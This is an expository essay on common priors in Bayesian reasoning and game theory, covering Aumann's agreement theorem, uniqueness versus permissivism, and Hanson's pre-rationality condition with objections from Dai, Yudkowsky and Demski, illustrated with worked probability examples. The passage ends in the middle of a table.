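The row player can guarantee a gain of at least 1 by playing Top, and the column player can limit the loss to 1 by playing Left. With a common prior, these are the only choices that rational players make. Suppose instead that both players are sure the other will avoid the safe option. The row player thinks there is a 2/3 chance of reaching one of the two 9s, and the column player thinks the chance is only 1/3. Each then expects to win 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3, which is more than the 2 each could expect from the safe option. Both choose rationally given their beliefs, though they cannot both win 3.

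Aumann found that in a wide range of two-player games, different priors allow both players to expect nearly the best payoff the game offers them. He concluded that analysis with different priors predicts too little and hides the players' conflict of interest. Hellman proved a limit on how much agents with nearly common priors can disagree, which weakens this complaint. Although the complaint gives economists a reason to want common priors in their models, it gives the players no reason to have them.

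### Arguments for uniqueness

Uniqueness is the thesis that any body of evidence permits exactly one state of belief. It would supply the premise that Aumann's argument needs. In Lederman's Bayesian version, there is one prior such that a fully rational agent's confidence in any claim is the probability this prior gives it after updating on the agent's evidence. A possible candidate is the philosopher Timothy Williamson's evidential prior, which is supposed to measure how strongly a person's knowledge supports a claim. Williamson does not say that a person's confidence ought to match this measure, but a defender of uniqueness could.

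Lederman also describes two weaker versions. One applies only to certain people and subjects, such as scientists with similar training who are discussing their own field. The other allows evidence to support a range of probabilities instead of a single number, but requires all rational agents with that evidence to have the same range.

One argument for uniqueness is that choosing between permitted beliefs would be arbitrary. Suppose the evidence permits a confidence of either 0.6 or 0.4 in a claim, and an agent at 0.6 knows this. Its evidence doesn't favor 0.6 over 0.4, so it might as well have tossed a coin. But tossing a coin seems a bad way to form an opinion about something unrelated to the coin, and a person who learned that they had formed an opinion this way would normally doubt it. If evidence permits only one level of confidence, an agent never faces such a choice.

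The agent could reply that it does have a reason to stay at 0.6. Suppose it measures error by the squared distance between its probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It then expects an error of

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

if it stays at 0.6, and

0.6 × 0.6² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.28

if it moves to 0.4. But an agent at 0.4 can do the same calculation and find that 0.4 is better. Each agent's reason for keeping its prior depends on that prior. A permissivist can accept this, since any assessment of a prior has to use some probabilities. To a defender of uniqueness, it looks like the same arbitrary choice again.

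The other main argument is that people need to rely on each other's conclusions. Suppose a doctor reads a scan and tells a patient that the chance of illness is 9/10. If they started with the same prior and the patient has no other evidence, the patient can adopt the doctor's figure without seeing the scan. If their priors may differ, the patient can't tell whether the figure reflects strong evidence in the scan or the doctor's near-certainty before reading it. Shared standards of reasoning let people use evidence they have never seen, and criticising those who depart from the standards helps to keep the standards shared.

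This argument is weaker for transparent agents, because an agent who knows another's prior can work out what the other's evidence implies under its own. Suppose the patient knows that the doctor's prior for the illness was 1/2, and they agree how often sick and healthy people have such scans. The scan raised the doctor's probability to 9/10, so such a scan is nine times as likely if the patient is ill as if the patient is healthy. If the patient's prior was 1/10, or odds of 1 to 9, the scan brings the odds to 1 to 1 and the probability to 1/2. The patient has made full use of the doctor's evidence without adopting the doctor's prior. Even for people who can't inspect each other, the argument supports having some shared standard, much as drivers need to agree on a side of the road, but doesn't show that evidence supports only one standard.

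### Which prior would be the required one

If there is a single rational prior, a traditional answer to what it is comes from the principle of indifference, under which an agent gives possibilities equal probability when it has no reason to favour any of them. But an agent can divide the same possibilities in different ways, and the principle can then give different priors.

Suppose two agents know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. The first spreads its probability evenly over lengths from 0 to 2 centimetres, so it assigns probability 1/2 to the next cube having a side of 1 centimetre or less. The second spreads its probability evenly over volumes from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres. A cube's side is 1 centimetre or less exactly when its volume is 1 cubic centimetre or less, so the second agent assigns the same event probability 1/8. The first agent's probability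 is not spread evenly over volumes, since it thinks a volume below 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 8. The two agents could inspect each other and find that they have the same evidence, that neither has made a mistake, and that they differ only in whether they describe cubes by length or by volume.

A more careful rule can sometimes avoid the conflict. If the agents also know that every side is at least half a centimetre, they could treat equal ratios as equally likely, so that a side between 1/2 and 1 has the same probability as one between 1 and 2. The corresponding volumes, from 1/8 to 1 and from 1 to 8, also span equal ratios, so each range has probability 1/2 whether the agents consider length or volume. But the rule fails if there is no minimum length, because there would be infinitely many halvings of the length, and their equal probabilities could not add up to 1. The rule also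 needs a justification for treating equal ratios, rather than equal lengths, as equally likely. Universal priors, which favour hypotheses that short computer programs can express, raise a similar question about the choice of programming language.

A defender of uniqueness can reply that a correct answer may exist even if nobody knows it. Lederman points out that rational agents can share a prior without knowing which one it is. The defender might add that the cube puzzle leaves out most of what a real agent would know, such as what factories usually make, and that this evidence could settle the answer.

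If the agents at 1/2 and 1/8 do not know the standard, they cannot use it to decide which of them should change. They might try to compromise by dividing their confidence between the two priors, but they would need weights for this, and the weights would themselves be a kind of prior. If each gave a weight of 3/4 to its original prior and 1/4 to the other, the first would move to 13/32 and the second to 7/32, leaving half the original gap between them.

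## The view that priors are personal

Savage's theory of rational choice does not require an agent to have any particular prior. It starts from a single agent's preferences among acts, where an act determines what the agent will get in each possible state. Savage set out seven axioms for these preferences, including one that requires them to form a consistent ranking. He proved that an agent that satisfies all seven chooses as if it had assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, then picked the act with the highest expected utility. Hédoin points out that this theory derives the probabilities and utilities together, while some other versions of expected utility theory take one of them as given.

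An observer could find an agent's probability for rain by offering it a choice between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If the agent prefers the urn when more than 60 balls are red and the rain when fewer than 60 are, its probability for rain is 0.6. Another agent might switch at 40 red balls, so its probability would be 0.4. Both can satisfy every axiom, because the axioms only constrain how a single agent's preferences relate to each other. In suggesting that an extra axiom could add common priors to the theory, Aumann concedes that Savage's own axioms do not imply them.

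This is why Morris found it odd that economists accept personal utilities but resist personal probabilities. Hédoin summarises him as holding that most defences of the common prior assumption are pragmatic. One such defence is that economists who allowed different priors could explain any behaviour by choosing the right ones. But they could do much the same by choosing the right utilities, and they have not concluded that everyone must have the same tastes. There are also limits on what can happen when priors differ. Hellman took this point from Morris and supported it with his own limits on disagreement.

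Another defence is that economists can describe apparent differences in priors more simply as errors in processing information, or as differences in utility. If a trader pays more than others for a share, perhaps she has misread the accounts or enjoys owning it. Hédoin objects that these defences, too, depend on an arbitrary division between preferences and probabilities. They are also hard to apply to transparent agents, because if the agents at 0.6 and 0.4 have checked each other's calculations and utilities and found no difference, neither description is true of them.

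Aumann himself held that rational people with the same information have no basis for different probabilities, which is not a pragmatic defence. Harsanyi likewise hoped that criteria such as simplicity and indifference would single out the rational probabilities. Hédoin doubts that they can, since even the chance of winning a lottery depends on whether the lottery is fair, and people may disagree about that. He sees a further difficulty in predicting other people. Suppose Ann has to guess whether Bob will wait for her at the station or in the square. Bob's choice depends on where he expects Ann to go, so her probability should depend on how he forms his. Hédoin argues that she should use a set of criteria only if she believes Bob uses them too, and that this belief is her own subjective judgement.

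This does not rule out a required prior, which could include a required probability that Bob reasons in some other way. If Bob were an artificial agent, Ann might also be able to find out how he reasons by reading his code. The argument does show that an agent cannot predict others just by working out what an ideally rational agent would believe.

### The case for permissivism

Someone who accepts uniqueness can grant all this about Savage's axioms and reply that the axioms are too weak, since an agent can satisfy them while being almost certain, for no reason, that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Permissivists need not defend such an agent. They can hold that evidence rules out a great many priors but still leaves more than one.

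The best argument that priors are personal is that the standards for judging hypotheses conflict, and nothing seems to fix exactly how much each should count. Suppose two scientists, Maria and Jonas, are comparing a law with one adjustable constant and a law with two. Both favour the simpler law, but Maria starts with odds of 2 to 1 in its favour and Jonas with 3 to 1. They then see data that the more complex law makes 2.5 times as probable as the simpler law does. Maria's odds become 2 to 2.5, so she gives the complex law a probability of 5/9. Jonas's become 3 to 2.5, so he gives it 5/11. They have the same evidence and value the same things in a theory, but they disagree about which law is more likely to be true.

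If uniqueness is true, at least one of them is irrational, and so is anyone whose starting odds differ from the correct ones by a hundredth. It is hard to say what could make one ratio correct so precisely. The version of uniqueness that allows a range of probabilities faces the same problem, because the range needs exact limits. A defender of uniqueness can answer, as with the cube puzzle, that correct values may exist even if nobody can find them. Permissivists think it more plausible that there are none.

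Another argument is that two agents might differ in their priors because they differ in how much risk of error they will accept. If error is again the squared distance from the truth, a probability of 0.5 guarantees an error of 0.25, while a probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. An agent that wants above all to avoid large errors will choose 0.5, and one that cares more about getting close to the truth may choose 0.9. Neither can justify its choice by its expected error, because calculating that requires a probability for the event, which is what the agent is trying to choose. This argument is less convincing than the one from competing standards, because an agent with no evidence has no more reason to choose 0.9 than 0.1.

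That weakness revives the objection that personal priors are arbitrary. Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg write in *Common Priors* that it would be very strange if rational beliefs could depend on seemingly arbitrary features that an agent started with.

Permissivists can reply that an agent assesses priors by its own probabilities, so it doesn't have to choose between them arbitrarily. Jonas can regard Maria's odds as just as permissible as his own, but because he thinks the simpler law is more likely, he also thinks his own odds are more likely to be accurate.

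Uniqueness doesn't remove the element of luck either. In Dai's example, a coin toss sets an AI's prior at 0.6 or 0.4. Under permissivism, the toss determines which rational beliefs the AI has, but if uniqueness holds and 0.6 is the one rational prior, it determines whether the AI's beliefs are rational at all.

These replies show that an agent can keep its prior without inconsistency, even if it knows that others are entitled to theirs, but they don't show that it can ignore how it came by that prior.

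### Whether a common prior needs a prior stage

In his 1998 comment, Gul raised the more basic problem of what it means to say that agents have a common prior. The phrase suggests an earlier time when they had no private evidence and all held the same probabilities. If there was such a time, as there is for card players before the deal, what the agents believed then is a question of fact, and Bayesian theory gives no reason why they should have had the same beliefs or known each other's. Gul also thought it odd to give players probabilities for their own actions, as Aumann's model does because its states include what each player will do.

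In other cases there was no earlier time, and the agents just have beliefs about the world and about each other. A theorist can still describe these beliefs with a set of states. Suppose agent 1 can see that it is raining but doesn't know whether agent 2, who cannot see, gives rain a probability of 0.4 or 0.5. The model needs a state for each possibility. It also needs states without rain, because agent 2 can't rule them out. Only one of these states is actual, and the others are included to represent what the agents believe. Gul argued that on this reading a prior over the states is an artefact of the notation. Nobody ever held it, so it is unclear what it would mean to accept that it is common. An AI whose beliefs are already formed when its training ends could be such a case.

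Dekel and Gul argue in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that theorists can justify treating the states and the information partitions as common knowledge among the players. They add that these justifications do not imply that the players have a prior over the states, let alone the same one.

Aumann replied that the prior stage, in which nobody has private information, can be hypothetical, because axiomatic arguments regularly rely on situations that never occurred. According to Hédoin, Aumann set out a model in which a player may acquire new information, and derived a common prior from the axioms that players with the same information have the same probabilities and that players update by Bayes' rule. He also thought there was no evidence or argument that people could have different priors and have common knowledge of the difference.

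Hédoin finds this reply circular, because the axiom about players with the same information is already an informal statement of the common prior assumption. He offers sports betting as an everyday example of people who have the same information and still disagree. Bettors seldom have exactly the same information, so the example is not decisive, but the charge of circularity is fair. Aumann shows that the assumption can be meaningful without an actual prior stage, but someone who thinks priors are personal will reject his axiom.

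Bonanno and Nehring answered Gul differently, by restating the assumption in terms of what the agents believe now. They use Gul's example of the two agents described above. Agent 1 knows whether it is raining and, whatever the weather, thinks agent 2 is equally likely to be at 0.4 or 0.5. All of this is common knowledge. The last column gives a quantity Y that depends on the state.

| State | Agent 1's probability, knowing the weather | Agent 2's probability, knowing its own opinion | Y |
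|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, agent 2 at 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rain, agent 2 at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Dry, agent 2 at 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Dry, agent 2 at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

No common prior fits these beliefs. Agent 1 thinks that agent 2's opinion is independent of the weather. But on agent 2's probabilities, rain is more likely in the states where agent 2 gives it a probability of 0.5 than in those where agent 2 gives it 0.4, so agent 2's opinion would carry some information about the weather. Aumann's theorem does not reveal this conflict because it applies only to events for which both agents' probabilities are common knowledge, and here the only such events are certain or impossible.

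Their expectations of Y do reveal it. Agent 1 expects 0.11 whether it sees rain or not. Agent 2 expects 0.12 whether it is at 0.4 or at 0.5. Both expectations are therefore common knowledge, and they are unequal. Bonanno and Nehring say that two agents have comprehensive agreement when they have no open disagreement of this kind about any aspect of their beliefs in a broad class that includes such expectations. They prove that comprehensive agreement is equivalent to having a common prior in a weak sense. The common prior assumption therefore has a meaning even for agents who never had a prior stage, because it describes a relation between their current beliefs.

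The sense is weak because the prior may give the actual state a probability of zero. In one of Bonanno and Nehring's examples, a person wrongly believes that Harsanyi's name is spelled "Harsaniy" and that everyone agrees on this, while a game theorist knows the correct spelling. A prior that gives the misspelling probability one counts as common to both of them, because the mistaken person doesn't know that they disagree. If that person could see what the game theorist believes, the disagreement would no longer be hidden, and even the weak condition would fail unless one of them changed their belief. For a stronger kind of common prior, Bonanno and Nehring also require that the agents' beliefs be free of error and that the agents commonly believe this.

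The restatement answers Gul's complaint about meaning, but it gives agents no reason to agree. Someone who thinks priors are personal can accept the theorem and still hold that two rational agents may openly expect different values of Y.

### What beliefs about beliefs can reveal

Comprehensive agreement is a condition on what is common knowledge, which involves infinitely many levels of belief about belief. A first-order belief is about the world, a second-order belief is about someone else's first-order beliefs, and so on. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, found that a common prior implies almost nothing about any finite number of these levels.

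In Lipman's example, an asset is worth either 1 or 2. Agent 1's prior probability that it is worth 1 is 2/3, and agent 2's is 1/3. Neither has any private evidence, and both priors are common knowledge, so the agents have no common prior. Lipman then builds a second situation in which the agents do have a common prior, but their beliefs match those in the first situation up to any chosen level. To match two levels, he uses eight equally likely states, with the asset worth 1 in states L1 to L4 and 2 in states H1 to H4.

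| Agent | Cells |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 | {L1, L2, H1}, {L3, L4, H2}, {H3, H4} |
| Agent 2 | {L1, H1, H2}, {L2, H3, H4}, {L3, L4} |

Suppose the true state is L1. Agent 1 assigns the low value a probability of 2/3, because two of the three states in its cell are low. Agent 2 assigns it 1/3. Agent 1 is certain that agent 2 assigns it 1/3, since agent 2 would do so in L1, L2 and H1. Similarly, agent 2 is certain that agent 1 assigns it 2/3. These are the same beliefs the agents had when their priors differed, but now the disagreement comes from private information.

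The two situations first differ at the third level. Agent 1 cannot exclude L2, where agent 2's cell would be {L2, H3, H4}. There, agent 2 would think that agent 1 was probably in {H3, H4} and certain of the high value. So agent 1 is not certain that agent 2 is certain that agent 1 is at 2/3. Each doubling of the number of states moves the discrepancy up one level. It cannot disappear, because that would take infinitely many equally likely states, and their probabilities could not add up to 1.

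Lipman proves that the same can be done for any beliefs in a model with finitely many states, as long as the agents' priors give positive probability to the same states. So nobody could show that two such agents lack a common prior by asking what they believe about each other's beliefs, however many levels the questions covered, because private information could always explain their answers. The same holds for agents whose communication gives them many levels of knowledge but never common knowledge.

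This result does not apply to agents who can inspect each other openly. If they read each other's priors and evidence, and it is common knowledge that they do, they reach all the levels at once rather than one at a time. They can also see directly that there is no private information of the kind Lipman's construction needs. Two agents at 2/3 and 1/3 that have pooled their evidence cannot suppose they are really in L1.

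### How often beliefs fit a common prior

A corollary of Lipman's result seems to favour the common prior assumption. If closeness is measured by comparing beliefs level by level, beliefs with a common prior can be found arbitrarily close to any others, so in this sense almost all priors are common. Lipman warns that this measure has drawbacks, and his construction also adds new states and private information as needed. *How common are common priors?* (Hellman and Samet 2012) instead holds the states and the agents' evidence fixed and varies only the probabilities. Whether a common prior is then typical or rare depends on how the agents' information partitions fit together.

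Aumann's four-state case illustrates the difference. Agent 1's cells are {α, β} and {γ, δ}, and agent 2's are {α, β, γ} and {δ}. Both agents compare α with β, so their beliefs can fit a common prior only if they give these two states the same odds. Suppose instead that agent 2 can also tell α apart from the other states, so its cells are {α}, {β, γ} and {δ}. Agent 1 still compares α with β and γ with δ, but agent 2 compares only β with γ. If agent 1 thinks α twice as likely as β and γ twice as likely as δ, and agent 2 thinks β three times as likely as γ, a prior that weights α, β, γ and δ in the ratio 12:6:2:1 fits both agents' beliefs. Any other odds would determine a common prior in the same way.

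Hellman and Samet call the altered partitions tight, which means that if either agent learned any more, the agents would have more common knowledge. For two agents whose cells all join into one block, the partitions are tight exactly when the total number of cells is one more than the number of states. The altered partitions are tight because they have five cells for four states, whereas Aumann's have only four cells. With finitely many states, any beliefs the agents hold fit a common prior if the partitions are tight. If the partitions are not tight, the beliefs that fit one are so sparse that a slight change to an agent's odds will usually destroy the fit.

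The reason is that partitions that are not tight contain loops. Gul's rain example has four states and four cells. If the state in which it rains and agent 2 puts the probability of rain at 0.4 has a weight of 6, then rain with agent 2 at 0.5 must also have a weight of 6, because agent 1 considers the two equally likely. Agent 2's even odds then give a weight of 6 to dry weather with agent 2 at 0.5, and agent 1's even odds give the same weight to dry weather with agent 2 at 0.4. But when agent 2 is at 0.4, the odds of dry weather to rain are 0.6 to 0.4, so the first state would need a weight of 4 instead of 6. A common prior exists only if following the odds around every such loop leads back to the starting weight.

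Harsanyi's models, in which every combination of the players' types is a state, always contain loops when there is more than one player and more than one state. His example of two firms, each with two possible cost levels, has four cells and four states. So the consistent beliefs he recommended are a very small part of the beliefs the firms could have. But this describes which beliefs are possible, not how agents come to have them. Two copies of the same program would share a prior even if common priors were very rare among all possible pairs of agents.

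### What inspection changes

When transparent agents pool their evidence, their partitions are an extreme case of partitions that are not tight. Suppose two agents do this and ten states remain possible. Each agent has a single cell containing all ten states, so they have two cells in total, while tight partitions would have eleven. Both agents judge the relative probability of every pair of these states, so their current beliefs fit a common prior only if their posteriors are equal.

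Inspection would therefore reveal the disagreement between the agents at 0.6 and 0.4 to both of them, but it need not give either a reason to move. Suppose the event is rain, and the agent at 0.6 did not know the other agent's prior before the inspection. When it discovers the 0.4, it updates by Bayes' rule. It multiplies its odds for rain, 3 to 2, by the ratio of the probability it had assigned to this discovery given rain to the probability it had assigned given no rain. If it thinks that whatever produced the other agent's prior had no connection with the weather, the ratio is 1 and it stays at 0.6. The agent at 0.4 can reason the same way and stay at 0.4.

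The discovery would change the agent's probability for rain only if its prior linked the other agent's prior to the weather. If it thought the other agent was twice as likely to have a prior of 0.4 before a dry day as before a rainy one, its odds for rain would fall to 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7. It might believe this if it thought the other agent's designers had seen a forecast.

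## The view that different priors require a dispute about their origins

When an agent discovers that another agent's prior differs from its own, whether it should change its mind depends on what it thinks produced the other's prior. Hanson argues that it should also consider what produced its own. If an accident gave two agents different priors, neither seems to have grounds for thinking that its own is better.

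People already reason this way about some of their beliefs. Hanson borrows a case from the philosopher William Talbott, in which a person is convinced that fleas sing, then learns that the belief came from an experiment that altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. Keeping the belief would seem irrational. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson imagines that someone has just stuck a probe into a person's brain and randomly changed their prior. The person would probably want to reverse the change. Hanson asks what would follow if agents thought the same way about the priors they have always had.

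### A model in which priors can vary

In the standard model, each agent has one prior for the whole set of states, so the model cannot represent doubt about anyone's prior. Agent 1 could be unsure whether agent 2's prior for rain is 0.6 or 0.4 only if that prior were 0.6 in some states and 0.4 in others.

Hanson solves this by combining many copies of the standard model into a larger one. The copies have the same states and information partitions, and differ only in which agents have which priors. A state of the larger model, which he calls a pre-state, is an ordinary state paired with an assignment of priors to agents. Call his two astronomers Ana and Ben, and suppose each could have received a prior that gives an open (infinite) universe a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3. There are two ordinary states, open and closed (finite), and four possible assignments of priors, so there are eight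 pre-states.

Once Ana and Ben have their priors, those priors are common knowledge, as before. To represent beliefs about how they got them, Hanson imagines an earlier pre-agent for each astronomer, who does not know which priors they will be assigned. The pre-agent's probabilities over the pre-states are the astronomer's pre-prior. The pre-agent need not have existed. Ana's pre-prior describes what she considers reasonable to believe about genes, upbringing and whatever else produces priors, setting aside her knowledge of which priors resulted.

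Hanson then requires each agent's prior and pre-prior to fit together. Write pᵢ for agent i's prior and qᵢ for its pre-prior. The pre-rationality condition is that for every ordinary event E and every possible assignment of priors p₁, …, pₙ,

qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

Ana's prior must equal her pre-prior updated on the fact that nature assigned these priors to her and Ben. The condition also applies to priors she could have received but didn't. If she could have received the 0.3 prior, then her pre-prior, updated on her having received it, must give an open universe a probability of 0.3. Hanson does not assume that Ana and Ben have the same pre-prior, because the condition only relates each agent's own beliefs to one another.

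### What follows for the astronomers

The left side of the equation depends on everyone's priors, but the right side depends only on agent i's. So once Ana's pre-agent knows Ana's prior, learning Ben's cannot change its probability for any ordinary event. This is Hanson's first theorem: in agent i's pre-prior, given agent i's own prior, every event is independent of the other agents' priors. Averaging over the priors the others might have also gives

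qᵢ(E | pᵢ) = pᵢ(E),

so Ana's own prior does carry information. Her pre-agent must think an open universe more likely on learning that Ana's prior favours one.

A corollary deals with exchanged priors. Let P be the prior that gives an open universe 0.7 and P′ the one that gives it 0.3. For Ana, the condition requires

q(open | Ana has P, Ben has P′) = P(open) = 0.7

q(open | Ana has P′, Ben has P) = P′(open) = 0.3.

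If she thought that nature was just as likely to have given each of them the other's prior, whether the universe was open or closed, Bayes' rule would make the two left sides equal. She cannot think this, because the left sides differ. The next table shows a pre-prior that gives open and closed universes equal probability and under which she could keep her 0.7.

| Ana's prior for open | Ben's prior for open | Chance of this assignment if open | Chance if closed | Ana's pre-prior for open, given the assignment |
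|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

Under this pre-prior, Ana tends to get the prior that suits her universe, and Ben gets one at random. Ben can keep his own prior if his pre-prior reverses their roles. Ana thinks the actual assignment, with her at 0.7 and Ben at 0.3, was 7/3 times as likely in an open universe as in a closed one, while Ben thinks it was 3/7 times as likely. This is the dispute about origins in Hanson's title. Each astronomer has to believe, as Hanson later put it, that "my prior had special origins".

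The argument depends on Ana accepting that she could have received Ben's prior. Aaronson asks how people can favour their own priors when, for all they know, someone "switched" them by accident at birth. Ana might answer that her prior is part of who she is, so nobody with Ben's prior could have been her. In Hanson's model, this means assigning zero probability to Ana having any other prior. The condition then does not constrain those cases, and a pre-prior of 0.7 for an open universe satisfies it. This answer is less convincing for a program, since a programmer can change one number in a file and leave everything else the same.

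### Inherited optimism and self-favouring priors

Ana's pre-agent would know nothing about genetics, because people learn about genetics during their lives. Hanson therefore lets the condition include any background information B:

qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ, B) = pᵢ(E | B).

Agents can then use what they have learned about where priors come from. Suppose a gene makes people optimistic or pessimistic, and a brother and sister each had an equal chance of inheriting their mother's optimism or their father's pessimism. The sister gives a new business a 0.6 chance of success, and the brother gives it 0.4. Under Mendel's rules, each could just as easily have received the other's gene, whatever the prospects of the business. By the corollary, a sibling who accepts those rules and satisfies the condition must have the same prior as the other.

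Hanson allows that a species' average attitude may be connected with the truth, since humans might have evolved to be more pessimistic in harsher surroundings. But this would not justify differences between siblings. He thinks copying priors from adults would not justify such differences either, because standard theories of culture give little reason to think some children are better at choosing which adults to copy. A child who learned more from the same adults would have different information, which belongs in the information partition, not the prior.

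Genes could not encode every difference of opinion between people. Cowen and Hanson (2004) point out in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that people can hold independent, detailed opinions on far more topics than there are bits in human DNA. But DNA could lead each person to believe that they reason better than others. People's views also depend on accidents, such as their mood when they first heard about a subject. If everyone trusts their own reasoning more than other people's, these accidents can produce endless disagreements.

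In their example, John believes, without any evidence, that he reasons better than Mary. He also accepts that if he had been Mary, he would have believed that Mary was the better reasoner. Cowen and Hanson say this violates "indexical independence". How well John reasons may depend on his intelligence and education, but it should not depend on whether the person asking is John.

Cowen and Hanson add that people who hold such priors are usually dishonest, in the sense that they criticise others for doing the same. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. They also estimate how rare it must be to meet the standard. If one person in ten thousand did so, among two billion people who each had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs should no longer have such disagreements. Cowen and Hanson know of none,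 apart from a few possible cases among cults and fans. This is weak evidence, since nobody has looked systematically for such pairs and two people who had stopped disagreeing might attract little attention. It also concerns the standards people apply to one another, which may not be requirements of rationality.

### A prior chosen by a coin toss

A simpler case is that of Dai's programmer, whose coin toss decides whether an AI's prior for heads on an unrelated toss is 0.6 or 0.4. If the AI's pre-prior is q, the condition requires

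q(heads | the AI's prior is 0.6) = 0.6

q(heads | the AI's prior is 0.4) = 0.4.

But if the tosses are independent, learning which prior the programmer chose does not change the probability of heads. Both left sides then equal q(heads), which cannot be both 0.6 and 0.4. So no pre-prior can both satisfy the condition and fit what the programmer says about the coins. To satisfy the condition, the AI would have to believe, for no reason, that the tosses are correlated, so that the programmer's coin helps to predict a later toss. For example, it could assign probability 3/10 to heads with the 0.6 prior, 3/10 to tails with the 0.4 prior, and 2/10 to each of the other two combinations.

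An AI in this position still has to assign some probability to heads, and the condition does not determine which. The condition rules out using an irrelevant coin to choose between different priors. If the programmer had installed the same prior whichever way the coin landed, any value, such as 0.5, 0.6 or 0.9, would have satisfied it. The violation also lies partly in the prior the AI would have had if the coin had landed the other way, which the AI cannot change.

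Dai suggested that the programmer may have been irrational to choose a prior in this way. That would not help people, whose priors depend partly on accidents of evolution, or the AIs they build.

Hanson proposed that an agent with a reasonable pre-prior that conflicts with its prior should replace the prior with whatever the condition says it should be, treating the old prior as just a label. Dai answered that this might leave an AI that assigns heads a probability of 0.6 with the same prior. If the AI believes the tosses are independent and its pre-prior for heads is also 0.6, then learning that it received the prior labelled "0.6" leaves the probability of heads at 0.6. Its actual prior therefore satisfies the condition, although the 0.4 prior it might have received would not.

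If an AI works out its pre-prior using the number the coin gave it, the pre-prior also depends on the accident of the coin flip. Hanson's repair requires a "reasonable" pre-prior, perhaps to prevent this. For a coin, 0.5 is an obvious candidate because the AI presumably knows how other coins behave. Astronomers considering the size of the universe have no comparable cases to use.

### Builders who are wrong

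The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an agent may have good reason to think its alternative self would have been mistaken. In his example, a lottery with three-digit tickets gives away kits for building an AI. Rational Riana wins one and builds an AI that assigns any ticket a 1/1000 chance of winning. If the draw had gone differently, Superstitious Sally would have won the kit. She thinks tickets in her hand are much more likely to win, and her AI would have assigned her next ticket a 1/10 chance.

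The condition would require Riana's AI to think that Sally's next ticket would have had a 1/10 chance of winning if Sally had won the kit. Riana's AI thinks the chance would have been 1/1000, so it violates the condition even though its beliefs about lotteries are sensible. Hanson accepted that someone who reasonably believes a crazy programmer would have given them crazy beliefs is not pre-rational as he defined it. He explained that his main purpose was to show that people who are not crazy, and who commonly believe this of one another, do not agree to disagree.

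This makes his claim more plausible, but agents now need a way to tell which priors are crazy. Ana cannot dismiss Ben's prior just because it makes an open universe unlikely, since every disagreement would then be an exception. Riana's AI can point to how it was made, since Riana calculated the chance from the number of possible tickets, which Sally ignored. Ana and Ben may have no such difference to point to. Hanson's argument is therefore aimed at priors that the agents themselves consider equally reasonable, the ones permissivists most want to let agents keep.

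### Why an agent should care about its pre-prior

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, finds both sides of this dispute partly convincing. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, he agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with an AI that knows a coin gave it its prior and keeps the prior anyway, even if it breaks no law of probability. But he doubts that pre-priors explain what is wrong. If a pre-prior is something a theorist adds to the description of an agent, the agent does not have one, and it is unclear why a conflict with it should matter to the agent. If a pre-prior instead describes beliefs the agent really has about what would have happened with another prior, the pre-prior account needs a theory of how to form such beliefs. Ordinary conditioning cannot provide them, because an agent that is certain of its own prior gives every other prior a probability of zero, and conditioning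 on one of those would mean dividing by zero.

Demski would prefer to state the requirement using only the agent's ordinary prior. He imagines a robot whose beliefs occasionally change because a cosmic ray hits its memory. Its designers could set its probabilities so that, if the damage is not too great, it repairs itself when it sees evidence that a ray has hit a particular memory cell. Similarly, a designer could make an AI that normally relies on a stored 0.6 but moves to 0.5 when it learns that someone chose the number by tossing a coin. This would be an ordinary update and would not require a pre-prior.

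This works because the designer decided in advance what the AI should fall back on. The robot can use its undamaged beliefs to correct the damaged ones, and a person whose prior changed after a brain probe can return to the earlier prior. Dai's AI has no earlier prior, so the cases that make Hanson's argument attractive differ in an important way from the priors to which he applies it.

Hanson replied to Demski that a procedure for making any agent fully rational from any starting point is too much to ask for, and that he was only proposing one more constraint. Demski answered that Dai's question was narrower, because the AI in it already obeys the usual rules of probability and choice. He drew a comparison with Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It would have been unfair to ask John Nash for a full theory of how players reach an equilibrium when he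 first proposed the idea. But later work found that reaching one is often difficult, which suggests that the idea demands too much. Demski thinks that a lasting failure to explain how agents could become pre-rational would likewise count against the condition.

Dai also objected that genes influence what people want as well as what they believe. If an agent should reason as if it did not yet know its prior, perhaps it should also act as if it did not yet know its utilities. It would then have to give up its personal tastes, which Dai considered absurd. Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world and values are about the agent, so only beliefs should stay fixed when the agent changes and the world does not.

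An agent's choices do not always reveal whether they reflect its probabilities or its utilities. Someone who gives rain a probability of 2/3 and cares equally about wet and dry days may choose exactly like someone who gives it 1/2 and cares twice as much about what happens when it rains. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* answers that calling an event unlikely still means something different from calling its outcomes unimportant. Agents that can read each other's code may find this distinction easier to apply, provided the code stores probabilities and utilities separately.

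### Whether repairs lead to agreement

Hanson concludes that two agents cannot have different priors if their accounts of where those priors came from are similar enough. This is true of agents who already satisfy his condition, but agents who start out violating it can agree on the origins of their priors, carry out his repair and still disagree.

Suppose a single coin toss decides which of two AIs gets a prior of 0.6 for some event and which gets 0.4. Both know this and accept that the toss was unrelated to the event. Each now adopts the probability that its pre-prior assigns to the event given the procedure but not the result of the toss. The next table shows three possible outcomes.

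| Pre-prior of the AI at 0.6 | Pre-prior of the AI at 0.4 | Gap before repair | Gap after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
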